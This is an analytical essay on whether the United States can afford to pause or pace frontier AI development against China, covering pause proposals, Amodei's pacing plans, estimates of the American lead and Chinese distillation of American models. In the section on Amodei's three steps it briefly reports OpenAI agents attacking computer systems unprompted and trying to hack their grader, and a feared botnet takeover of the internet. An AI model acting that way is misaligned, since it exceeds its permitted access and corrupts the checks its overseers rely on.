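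Thinking of AI as a race may also narrow people's idea of losing. The newsletter Nonzero argued in 2023, in *Fear not the Chinese bots*, that America was more likely to lose to China by falling into chaos than by being conquered. AI would worsen unemployment and political hatred in America, while China held back and watched the results. That argument depended on China being the more cautious country, as its strict draft rules then suggested. If the United States paused and China did not, China would face the harms first. Americans could learn from Chinese mistakes with jobs and propaganda, but they would have no chance to learn from a mistake that led to an uncontrolled superintelligence.

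### An objection to every safety rule

Any serious safety rule slows American developers or raises their expenses, which helps their rivals. So if the worry about China were enough reason to reject a pause, it would also seem to be enough to reject testing, security and every other precaution that has these effects.

Scott Alexander makes this point with numbers in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. He finds the effect of safety rules on the race "too small to matter", and isn't sure whether they would help China or hurt it. By his figures, as summarized in a reply, *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, the United States has about ten times as much compute as China, and safety rules would add at most 1 or 2 percent to the cost of training. Chip export policy matters far more, since it could move the American advantage anywhere between 1.7-fold and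 30-fold. Alexander also complains that some people who oppose safety rules because of China are happy to sell it chips.

This refutes the idea that America must never do anything that slows it down, but it is a much weaker argument for a pause. If a 2 percent rise in costs slows progress by about 2 percent, then a year of higher costs shortens America's lead by about a week. A six-month halt would shorten it by up to six months. Someone can consistently accept losing a week but not six months, and that is roughly Alexander's position. He supports a global pause, but in the autumn of 2026 he came out against stopping alone.

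### Stopping whatever the others do

Alexander rejects a position he calls SURA, or "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness". Under the definition quoted in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026), companies that take the danger seriously must stop, their employees must quit, and countries must ban or heavily restrict AI progress, even if they expect China to keep racing.

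The Swedish statistician Olle Häggström makes the strictest current case for a pause. He compares AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon, where the only sensible thing is to stop the car. He likened the proposal in Dario Amodei's first essay on pacing to slowing to 50. He revised that to 85 after the second essay, in which Amodei promised that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model for research on more capable AI. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) supposes that six more generations of models remain before the company can no longer stop its own AI. The six waits would then add 84 days, or less than three months, of extra life.

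Amodei would like a waiting period of 60 to 90 days for the whole industry, which by the same calculation would give 12 to 18 months. But Anthropic won't adopt it without guarantees that its competitors will too. Häggström thinks this violates an obvious moral principle, that anyone on track to destroy the world should unconditionally take any chance to delay or avoid doing so.

The principle is hard to reject as a rule for one's own conduct. Carlsmith lists it among the reasons for dropping out of a race, since a developer may decide that destroying humanity is unacceptable even if someone else will do it anyway. But a government also has to consider what happens to its citizens after it stops, and here even Häggström's allies hesitate. Mowshowitz defends SURA against Alexander, but agrees that a global pause probably won't happen and that many of the good outcomes still possible don't involve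 one. He also accepts that extreme forms of SURA could make things worse if there is no global pause.

The fog metaphor leaves out this problem. A driver who stops is safe from the canyon, but if an uncontrolled AI would harm every country, a pause in the United States would not protect Americans from one built in China.

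## The case for slowing down only on conditions or together with China

Most people who campaign to slow AI start from that problem. They want the United States and China to build the means of slowing down together, rather than have the United States stop while China carries on. Some also want the democracies to slow down before there is an agreement, but by no more than their lead allows.

### How few people ask to stop alone

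In Scott Alexander's comic dialogue *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, published on his blog Astral Codex Ten in March 2026, a supporter of a pause keeps proposing an agreement with China that each side could enforce. The opponent keeps replying that America can't pause unilaterally. The supporter even suggests better objections, such as that China might refuse or might sign and then cheat, but the opponent takes up none of them.

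Under the supporter's plan, the United States and China would first build what they need to monitor each other's data centres. They would then agree on a red line that would trigger the pause, and on green lines, the controls over AI they would want in place before ending it. People could keep using existing chatbots, because only the training of new models would slow.

Alexander backs up the supporter with statements by three real campaigners. PauseAI, the biggest activist group in the area, mainly asks for an international pause under a treaty that China would also have to sign. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate of a pause, writes in his book that the goal is not for the reader's country to "unilaterally cease AI research and fall behind". David Krueger, the keynote speaker at a round of pause protests, describes company leaders agreeing to a conditional pause first, then the United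 States and China, and then the rest of the world.

The supporter in the dialogue promises to criticise anyone who really wants a one-sided pause. By the autumn some people did, and Alexander kept the promise by attacking SURA. The dialogue fairly represents what the leading campaigners wanted in the spring, but Sanders and Casar's bill would bind American developers regardless of what China did.

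A conditional pause fully answers the objection that pausing would hand China the lead, but it may never happen. One supporter admits that China might not agree, and suggests preparing a framework to use after a "warning shot", an accident that alarms both governments. Until then, American development would continue at full speed. Anyone who expects AI that gives a decisive advantage within a year or two also needs a plan for the time before a treaty.

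### A request for the means to slow down

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement signed by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies by July, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The signatories include Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta AI and Thinking Machines, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, a discussion from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, Leicht and Singer (2026) report that the number of signatories had grown to nearly 1,400 by mid-September.

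The statement's premise is that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, adds in a personal comment that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". These people know the pressure firsthand, but they also have an interest in describing it as irresistible, since nobody can blame a company for not slowing down if it had no choice.

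The statement doesn't commit anyone to slowing down. A person could sign it and still want development to go at full speed until some danger appears, which probably helps explain why so many senior people signed. Their signatures are good evidence that they want the option of slowing down, but much weaker evidence that they would use it.

The tools for such a slowdown hardly exist yet. Anton Leicht points out that the industry would first have to agree on what counts as paced research. It could limit what models can do, the compute used for research, or how companies divide their resources between running current models and developing new ones. It would then need a way to check compliance, and a government willing to bind any company that refused. Scott Singer calls the science of verification "nascent" and says it is not yet clear what is technically possible.

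### Amodei's three steps

Puel (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei pide que se frene el desarrollo de la IA* that in January 2026 Amodei thought slowing AI was basically impossible, because autocracies would carry on if democracies held back. By September he had changed his mind. AI was contributing much more to developing its own successors, and over the summer a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems without being asked to and tried to hack the program that graded their work. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm that behaved as badly could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

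He proposed three steps, which need not come strictly in order.

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress", with help from their governments where the law gets in the way.
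3. The democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify that the other side is complying.

The second step would slow developers in the United States and allied countries but not in China, so it is itself an allied pause in the broad sense, though much gentler than a halt. Amodei rejects a pause partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first, so he needs a reason to think his own slowdown would not let them. His answer, as Bauschard reports it, is that the democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead over Chinese projects.

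Amodei also wants to protect that lead by restricting China. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei would keep export controls in place while seeking an agreement, and that he supports the Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills on export controls in his second essay. Seth (2026) reports in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* that Anthropic repeated its call for tighter controls in July. If such measures work, they slow rivals, and each month of American delay then shortens the lead by less than a month.

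Export controls would have to work very well. Amodei hopes for an extra year or two to work on alignment, but *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which he says that American companies are "rarely more than 6-12 months ahead" of Chinese models. If China continues at its normal speed, a one-year delay uses up even a 12-month lead. An 18-month delay with a nine-month lead would leave the countries level only if Chinese developers worked at half speed during the delay, and a two-year delay with a six-month lead would require them to work at quarter speed. Unless export controls slow China that much, the second step can't provide the time Amodei wants, and he needs the third.

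Bauschard sees a contradiction in the plan because Amodei warns that advanced AI may escape human control, yet assumes that it would obey the Chinese government. This criticism is only partly fair, since in the passage Bauschard quotes, Amodei says that Chinese projects would also risk misalignment, and that they could dominate the democracies militarily if they avoided it. But the criticism does bear on how much of the lead to give up. The more likely China is to lose control of its systems, the less its military threat matters, and the more it matters whether American developers would keep control of theirs any better.

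### A waiting period in law, and a shorter one in practice

Amodei published his second essay on 30 November, 11 days after Anthropic's shares began trading. He now outlined a law for companies at or near the frontier instead of an agreement among companies. It would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and it would block the training or deployment of models that reached certain levels of ability without matching improvements in safety.

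The new element is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve its successors, and an agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Researchers could keep working in the meantime, but only with help from older models, so each generation would take longer to speed up the next.

A law also avoids a legal problem with the September plan. Companies that agree to develop products more slowly may break antitrust law, which restricts cooperation between competitors. Some of them therefore want an exemption. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls that request a ruse. If a statute imposed the same wait on every company, they would not need to make a deal. But an American statute would not bind China, so this part of Amodei's plan is as one-sided as Sanders and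 Casar's bill, though the two would use different amounts of the lead.

Anthropic is also taking some steps by itself. It has adopted the 14-day wait that Häggström criticised, during which it can still use a new model for safety and security work. It has delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that no particular incident led to the delay, which Amodei said would give the company time to improve security and alignment. The company is moving more than 100 additional technical staff to safety-related work and has paused the general release of new frontier models until it has better filters against misuse. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Amodei describes these steps as experiments rather than permanent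 commitments.

Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated how much time the waiting periods would gain. The table gives the middle of a wide range of results.

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days, required by law | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
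| 14 days, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

The estimate for the legal wait is generous, because it assumes the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. The figures for the 14-day wait are far below the 84 days Häggström calculated, because he added up the waits as if research stopped during them, whereas in Lifland's model it continues more slowly.

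The delay in pretraining gains even less. In Lifland's model, it would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks the true figure is a little higher. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both could be right. A company can lose its place in the market in six weeks, but the delay would hardly change when the world gets dangerous AI, because Anthropic's other research and everyone else's would continue.

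The legal waiting period is long enough to affect the American lead over China. Suppose it delays American developers by 3.5 to 5 months while China continues at its normal speed. A 12-month lead would shrink to 7 to 8.5 months, which still leaves some time to spare at the critical moment. A six-month lead would shrink to 1 to 2.5 months. An agency that used its power to double the wait could accidentally eliminate a short lead, so it would need a good estimate of the lead first.

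### Trading restrictions for an agreement

Amodei's third step leaves open why China would agree to slow down. Leicht and Singer note that China's foreign ministry dismissed his September appeal as "fearmongering". In October, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argued in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that Beijing will never accept a pacing deal that keeps China permanently in second place. They conclude that the United States must be ready to threaten "throttling", or holding back China's AI development, and to give it up in exchange for a deal in which both countries pace themselves.

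Whether China would gain from a joint slowdown depends on what it expects to happen without one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that China is ten months behind the United States and expects to catch up within two years. A deal that slowed both countries equally would keep it ten months behind, so China would have to give up on catching up. Now suppose that without a deal, the United States would tighten its restrictions until China was 20 months behind. The same deal would then leave China ten months behind instead of 20. If China still refused to stay second permanently, the United States could also offer to lift some existing restrictions, which would let China narrow the gap while both countries kept to a safe speed.

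Amodei would use export controls differently. He would keep them in place during negotiations to protect the lead, whereas a trade works only if the United States is willing to give something up. The United States could try to do both by keeping today's controls and bargaining only with the threat of new ones. But that would leave China about as far behind as it is now, and Goldstein and Salib think China would refuse such terms if they were permanent.

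Throttling also weakens the argument that a country that pauses alone has less to bargain with, because it can restrict chip sales whether or not its own developers are working at full speed. If the negotiations fail, the restrictions still slow China down, so a limited US slowdown would give up less of the American lead than it would without them.

The danger is that China responds to the threat without signing. It could put more money into making its own chips, which would weaken the threat each year. Bauschard cites a warning from FP Analytics that Beijing might act against Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects if it thought the United States was about to gain a lasting advantage. A threat to widen the gap could encourage that fear unless the offer of a deal was just as believable. The proposal would also fare badly if Washington suddenly changed course, because China would have given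 up progress it could not get back in return for the removal of restrictions that a later president could restore.

### Too much for some and too little for others

Some opponents think even this middle course gives too much away. Garekar (2026) reports in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that Trump rejected a slowdown within days of Amodei's first essay, and that he and his allies called the companies' fears overblown or self-serving. Leavy thinks the rules Amodei wants would hand the open-weight market to China, whose Qwen model had three billion downloads in six months. Amodei wants tests before release and an owner who can withdraw a model when something goes wrong, but nobody can withdraw an open-weight model once people have downloaded it.

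The commercial objection is weaker against the November plan. Its rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so American developers might still be free to release less advanced open models that could compete with Chinese ones. The broader charge that slowing down is a gift to China has some truth, since even the legal waiting period would probably shorten the lead by some months. Whether that loss is too large depends on how long the lead is and what the extra time would achieve.

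Critics on the other side doubt that the companies will restrain themselves. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Amodei is asking everyone to slow down while running the company that is winning. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), he adds that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties, and that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's share sale. Amodei's November proposals partly address the point about penalties, because they would let the government block both releases and internal training. But they are still proposals, and Anthropic can reverse the steps it has actually taken whenever it likes.

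Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that the United States can take reasonable precautions despite competition from China, and he supports the three export-control bills. But he calls the safety standard that Anthropic hopes to spread through the industry still "woefully inadequate". If he is right, a short delay could make developers more careful with today's systems but still leave them unable to control superintelligence.

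Lifland would have the United States pause AI research and development as soon as possible, then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race regardless of what it was offered, American developers would resume, but as slowly as they could without losing, while the government looked for ways to slow China down. This plan would shrink the American lead during negotiations, whereas under Krueger's the United States would keep its lead if China refused, because it would pause only after reaching an agreement.

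## How large the American lead is and how fast a pause would use it up

How much the democracies could slow down without losing their lead depends on how the lead is measured. China's best models are less than a year behind America's, but the United States has about nine times as much computing power from its chips. A six-month pause looks dangerous given the gap in models but tolerable given the gap in computing power.

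### Months behind

Analysts measure the lead in months by taking the best Chinese model and finding when an American model first did as well. If a Chinese model released in November matches an American one from March, the lead is eight months. No single test covers everything a model can do, so the *Epoch Capabilities Index*, from the research group Epoch AI, combines many tests into one score for comparing models over time.

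In May 2026 Anthropic put the American lead at "at least several months". In November Amodei said it was rarely more than 6 to 12 months. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026), a news analysis from the same month, described Chinese models as falling up to nine months behind under export controls and a crackdown on distillation. Nine months is therefore a fair figure for worked examples, though the true lead could easily be three months longer or shorter.

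Other estimates, given as percentages, make the lead look much smaller. Bloomberg Intelligence found that Chinese models trailed by 10 to 15 percent on average over the year before June 2026, by 9 percent in May and 6 percent in June, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By October the figure was about 3 percent, according to *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) in the state-run China Daily.

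These percentages don't convert into months. Suppose the best American model scores 80 on a test and the best Chinese model 70, and a year later they score 97 and 94. The gap has fallen from ten points to three, but the Chinese model now makes twice as many mistakes as the American one, up from one and a half times as many. The Chinese model could be nine months behind in both years.

Public comparisons also miss models that outsiders can't test, such as Claude Mythos Preview when only selected partners had it. If American companies keep a new model to themselves for four months and Chinese companies release theirs at once, a true lead of nine months looks like five. But Chinese laboratories have started keeping their best models proprietary, so outsiders may now know less about those models too.

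Two American developers have published some data on their unreleased models. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reported the trend in pretraining loss for Anthropic's models, a month after OpenAI reported its own. Loss measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. It leaves out the later stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. The US government could demand such figures from every American developer, but not from Chinese ones.

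### Nine times the chips

Analysts estimate compute by taking chip sales and production, converting the chips to a common unit, and subtracting those not yet installed. This leaves a lot of room for error. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the world's installed compute at the end of 2025 was equivalent to about 16 million of Nvidia's H100 chips if installation takes three months, and about 12 million if it takes six. Dividing the total between countries is even harder because smugglers don't report their sales.

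AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* estimated that the United States had about 75 percent of advanced AI chips in 2024 and China had 15 percent, a ratio of five to one. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) put the shares at 77 and 12 percent, a little over six to one. Scott Alexander used a ratio of ten to one in November 2025. The most recent estimate is nine to one, from Parrack's *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026), an analysis for the research group Forethought. The methods differ, so part of the rise in the ratio since 2024 may not be real.

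China's own factories don't make enough chips to account for even its small share of AI computing power. Anthropic cites an analysis in which Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, produces 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Google and Amazon also make AI chips, which adds to the American total. Chinese developers fill the gap with American chips that they stockpiled before the export controls or smuggled in. Federal prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China.

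Chinese companies can also rent access to American chips they aren't allowed to buy. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train their main models on restricted chips in Southeast Asian data centres, and the export controls don't prevent this because they cover the sale of chips but not remote access. The House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 in January 2026 to close this gap, but the Senate had not passed the bill by May.

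How much more compute the United States adds than China depends heavily on American policy. Alexander, in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, uses projections of how much each country would add during 2026. Without smuggling, the United States would add 31 times as much as China. With smuggling at its usual rate, it would add ten times as much, and if Washington allowed sales of advanced chips to China, only about twice as much.

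Those figures describe new chips, and the total stock changes more slowly. Suppose the United States starts with nine times China's stock and doubles its own in a year. By the end of that year, the ratio would rise to about 14 to one without smuggling, stay near nine and a half to one with it, or fall to about three to one if Washington allowed the sales.

### Why so many chips buy so few months

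A ninefold advantage in compute gives a lead of only months because developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less compute. A country with a ninth of the leader's compute can match the leader's current model once better methods have cut the compute needed to train that model by a factor of nine.

How long a follower would take to catch up is disputed, because estimates differ on how fast the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) paper *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives the standard estimate, based on models from 2012 to 2023, as threefold a year. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates about sixfold. MIRI's own estimate for 2023 to 2025 is 16-fold to 60-fold. MIRI fitted a line through the models that had reached each level of ability with the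 least compute so far, which is close to what a follower tries to do.

The table converts these rates into time. It includes a smaller advantage, measured between laboratories rather than countries, because laboratories train the models. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart.

| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Worth of a 9-fold advantage | Worth of a 3.5-fold advantage |
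|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 24 months | 14 months |
| 6-fold | 15 months | 8 months |
| 16-fold | 10 months | 5 months |
| 60-fold | 6 months | 4 months |

The arithmetic is rough because it assumes that Chinese developers learn of each improvement immediately and that both sides put the same share of their chips into training. With Epoch's rate or MIRI's, a 3.5-fold compute advantage equals a lead of four to eight months, which is close to the estimates based on what models can do. Alexander's view that ten times the compute equals a lead of one to two years implies that the compute needed for a given capability falls more slowly, between threefold and tenfold a year.

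The same conversion shows why he thought ordinary safety rules too cheap to matter. He estimated the budgets of METR and Apollo Research, another nonprofit that tests models, at roughly $5 million and $15 million. He allowed a large company $25 million for the same work, or 0.1 percent of the cost of a $25 billion training run. People at AI companies told him that delay and complexity would bring the true cost closer to 1 percent, and he added another 1 percent for the next round of rules, such as outside audits and checks on where chips are. The full 2 percent would reduce a tenfold advantage to 9.8-fold. At Epoch's rate, that would shorten the lead by about four days, whereas chip sales that cut the advantage from tenfold to twofold would eventually shorten it by about 11 months.

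His estimate covers disclosure and testing. A pause costs time directly, so its effect on the lead needs a different calculation.

### The lead after a pause

The simplest version is one line:

**lead after = lead before + (own speed − rival speed) × length of pause**

The table starts from a nine-month lead. Speeds are fractions of normal speed, so a full stop is 0 and half-speed pacing is 0.5. "Normal" means the speeds at which the lead would hold steady.

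| American policy | American speed | Chinese speed | Lead afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-month full stop | 0 | 1 | 3 months |
| Six-month full stop | 0 | 0.5 | 6 months |
| Six months of half-speed pacing | 0.5 | 1 | 6 months |
| Twelve-month full stop | 0 | 1 | China 3 months ahead |

How long the lead would last depends as much on China's speed as on American policy. Chinese developers might fall below full speed if they depend on copying American work. A nine-month lead would last 18 months if the United States stopped completely while China moved at half speed, or if the United States slowed to half speed while China moved at full speed.

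The effect of a pause also depends on the size of the lead at the start. If a rival continued at full speed, a six-month pause would erase a six-month lead, the low end of Amodei's range, and halve a twelve-month lead, the high end. In an earlier interview with ChinaTalk, he imagined a two-year lead, of which the United States might spend six months on safety. That would have used a quarter of the lead, but six months is two-thirds of a nine-month lead, the midpoint of his range.

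The formula assumes that American developers return to normal speed on the day the pause ends. They might be slower if researchers had left for other jobs. They might be faster if companies had kept building data centres during the pause, because they would restart with much more compute than they had when they stopped. Investors would have to keep paying for those data centres, which seems more likely under pacing, when companies can still sell better models, than under a long halt.

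### Forethought's case that America can afford pacing

Parrack accepts that pacing makes AI safer and asks only whether the United States has a large enough lead to do it. The proposal is to slow AI development, for instance by capping the compute that laboratories use for research, not to stop it.

The argument starts from a leading American laboratory's 3.5-fold advantage in compute. More compute lets a laboratory run more experiments at once and more AI researchers, but research doesn't speed up in proportion because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. Parrack estimates that 3.5 times the compute gives about 1.9 times the research speed when both laboratories have equally capable models. On this estimate, speed grows roughly with the square root of compute, so four times the compute would double the speed.

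*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) models software progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45. If labour stays fixed, 3.5 times the compute gives about 1.8 times the progress. If the extra chips also provided 3.5 times the labour, in the form of AI researchers, they would give 3.5 times the progress. Parrack's figure is close to the lower of these two estimates.

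An American laboratory could then match its Chinese counterpart's research speed with about 29 percent of its own compute and use the rest for safety, security and customers. If it kept twice as much compute for research as the Chinese laboratory, it would still work about 1.4 times as fast. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) give an example of such a cut, in which a company reduces research on new capabilities from 66 percent of its compute to 20 percent.

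Parrack adds that pacing might not slow development at all, because rushing also causes delays. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release had already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. The argument is plausible for one accident-prone company, but it can't justify a deep cut in everyone's research.

The larger difficulty is that the record doesn't show American laboratories progressing 1.9 times as fast as Chinese ones. If they were, the lead would grow by almost a month every month, and no estimate for 2026 shows that. Chinese developers must be making up the difference, probably because reaching a known result is easier than finding a new one. So American laboratories that cut their research compute to the Chinese level might not keep pace with China. They might slow to about half their normal speed while China continued at its usual speed. By the square-root rule, Dean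 and Larsen's example company would drop to 55 percent of its normal speed. If the whole American frontier did this for a year, a nine-month lead would shrink to about three and a half months, which may be an acceptable loss.

The first of three objections Parrack considers is that China may pool its compute while the United States can't. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, argues that "national compute totals are not what matter", because China needs only one laboratory with enough chips. In its view, China can already match training runs on about 100,000 chips, though a single frontier model may need millions by 2030. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, China puts 10 percent of the world's compute into one national effort, while the leading American company has 15 to 20 percent. This cuts the American advantage from 3.5-fold to at most twofold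 and removes most of the room for pacing.

Pooling does less to weaken Parrack's other claim, that the United States could run far more AI workers than China. If China put half its compute into research and the United States matched that amount, the United States would have 17 times as much left for deployment as China. If four American laboratories each had to match a pooled Chinese project, the United States would still have 14 times as much.

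The second, more serious objection is that export controls might fail while the United States is going slowly. If the national ratio fell to two to one and each laboratory's advantage shrank in proportion, the leading American laboratory would have about 0.8 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart and would be the slower of the two even at full effort. Washington has no say over whether China pools its chips, but it can decide whether to sell chips to China. Someone who favours pacing because of the American advantage in chips therefore has a strong reason to oppose selling them.

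The United States might also lose its lead by accident. A government that planned to keep a three-month lead would be relying on an estimate that could be wrong by more than three months. Parrack argues that if the two countries' models were equally capable, nine times the compute would still let the United States run several AI defenders for every Chinese AI attacker. That advantage would help less if China were well ahead, because nine copies of a weaker system may be unable to do what one stronger system can. The extra chips would help American developers catch up, provided they noticed in time that they had fallen behind.

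### Better methods and fewer chips

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December that algorithmic progress, meaning better methods rather than more compute, has driven most of the growth in capabilities in recent years, which is a reason to trust the advantage in chips less. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and public estimates have typically been too high. A commenter on backslashN (2026), *backslashN's Shortform*, points out that the very strongest models may have used more.

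A cluster of 100,000 H100 chips running at 40 percent of its peak could perform 10^26 operations in about a month. If CSIS is right that China can assemble a cluster of that size, lack of know-how is the main thing stopping a Chinese laboratory from training such a model. Knowledge is much harder to keep from a rival than chips are. The AI Futures Project calls algorithmic secrets "leaky." Researchers change employers, companies publish papers, and competitors learn a lot just by talking to a model. A stolen method also works immediately on whatever chips the thief already has.

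This also affects what a pause would stop. California's AI safety law sets its threshold for frontier models at 10^26 operations, and some very capable models may now fall below it, according to *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026), a report in Taiwan's Liberty Times (自由時報). In June, Anthropic had proposed lowering the regulatory threshold to a tenth of its current level. A pause that banned only runs above 10^26 operations would still allow substantial American progress, so it would use up less of the lead than a full stop, but it would also delay dangerous systems by less.

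But Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Both statements can be true because a finished method may need few chips to use but many to discover, since researchers also have to test the ideas that don't work. Anthropic made this argument in May, when it described algorithmic improvements as a product of compute and not a substitute for it. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses a model in which spending on compute contributes to algorithmic progress, so slower growth in compute also slows algorithmic progress. The think tank CNAS (2025) concluded from similar reasoning that the American lead should widen if export controls increasingly held China back.

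Some methods also help much only in large training runs. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives a hypothetical example of a technique that saves a tenth of the compute when training a small model but makes a very large run four times as efficient. A rival with few chips could steal that technique and gain little from it.

Chips therefore give the United States an advantage in finding methods, but the advantage lasts only as long as American companies can keep those methods secret. Anthropic seems to agree. It let METR study how much AI was speeding up its research, then redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes the aim as removing information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Parrack, like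 Christiano, would use some of the time gained by pacing to secure the laboratories. Given Kaplan's statement, that is a better use of the time than it would be if the lead were all in chips.

### When a month is worth more

The formula assumes the same amount of progress every month, but monthly progress at the frontier has been increasing. The best score on Epoch's index began growing 90 percent faster in April 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. AI's help with research has since added to the pace. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reads METR's report as evidence that Anthropic's progress has already doubled, and calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

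Suppose the lead is nine months of progress at the old pace, and AI then doubles the speed of research. The table compares six months of continued American research with a six-month stop.

| Who speeds up | Lead after six months without a pause | Lead after a six-month stop |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 9 months | 3 months |
| American developers only | 15 months | 3 months |
| Both countries' developers | 9 months | China 3 months ahead |

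If American developers have doubled their pace, a six-month pause leaves their lead 12 months smaller than it would have been without one, instead of six, whether or not Chinese developers have also doubled theirs. If only the Americans have sped up, most of that loss is growth they give up, and they are still ahead when the pause ends. If both have, China overtakes them before then.

Which case is more likely depends on what is causing the acceleration. METR attributes 80 percent of it at Anthropic to AI. Tadepalli argues that the company would also have increased its research compute to make use of its more productive researchers, which brings AI's share below half. If so, Chinese laboratories can't get the full speed-up without more chips. But they can get part of it from American models, which Anthropic says they already use as research tools. If a pause kept those models on sale, Chinese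 developers could keep using them to speed up their work while American research stood still.

China might instead go through the same acceleration nine months after the United States. A six-month pause would then still leave American developers three months ahead. If Cotra's extrapolation is roughly right, that three-month lead could mean a bigger difference in ability than the full nine-month lead did before research sped up.

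## How much Chinese progress depends on American progress

Opponents of a national pause often argue both that China would overtake the United States and that Chinese companies stay close only by copying American models. The newsletter writer mtslive points out in *America First* that these claims are in tension. If Chinese progress depends on American progress, a slowdown in America alone would slow China too, even without a treaty. How much China would slow depends on what its developers borrow and how long the supply would last once American research stopped.

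### Distillation of American models

Distillation requires a huge number of answers from the stronger model. The step-by-step reasoning behind an answer is especially useful, so some American developers hide it. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, but Chinese companies reach it through resellers that open thousands of accounts under false identities.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) reported that three companies had made more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax made 13 million, Moonshot 3.4 million and DeepSeek 150,000. In June, according to Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of making 28.8 million exchanges through more than 25,000 accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) reported larger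 figures still.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

These counts measure effort better than benefit. Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' questions to Claude and displayed its answers as their own, so part of the traffic served customers, though both companies also collected exchanges for training.

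The NSA, CISA and FBI made a stronger claim in September in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They call distillation the "critical core" of model development at six Chinese companies. They also accuse Moonshot of using a significant amount of data from Fable 5, Anthropic's best public model at the time, to train Kimi K3, a very large open-weight model released in July. But they don't estimate how much slower these companies would be without distillation, and some of their dates look wrong. They list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek copied to train R1 and V3, although R1 came out in January 2025 and GPT-5 in August. They may mean later versions of DeepSeek's models.

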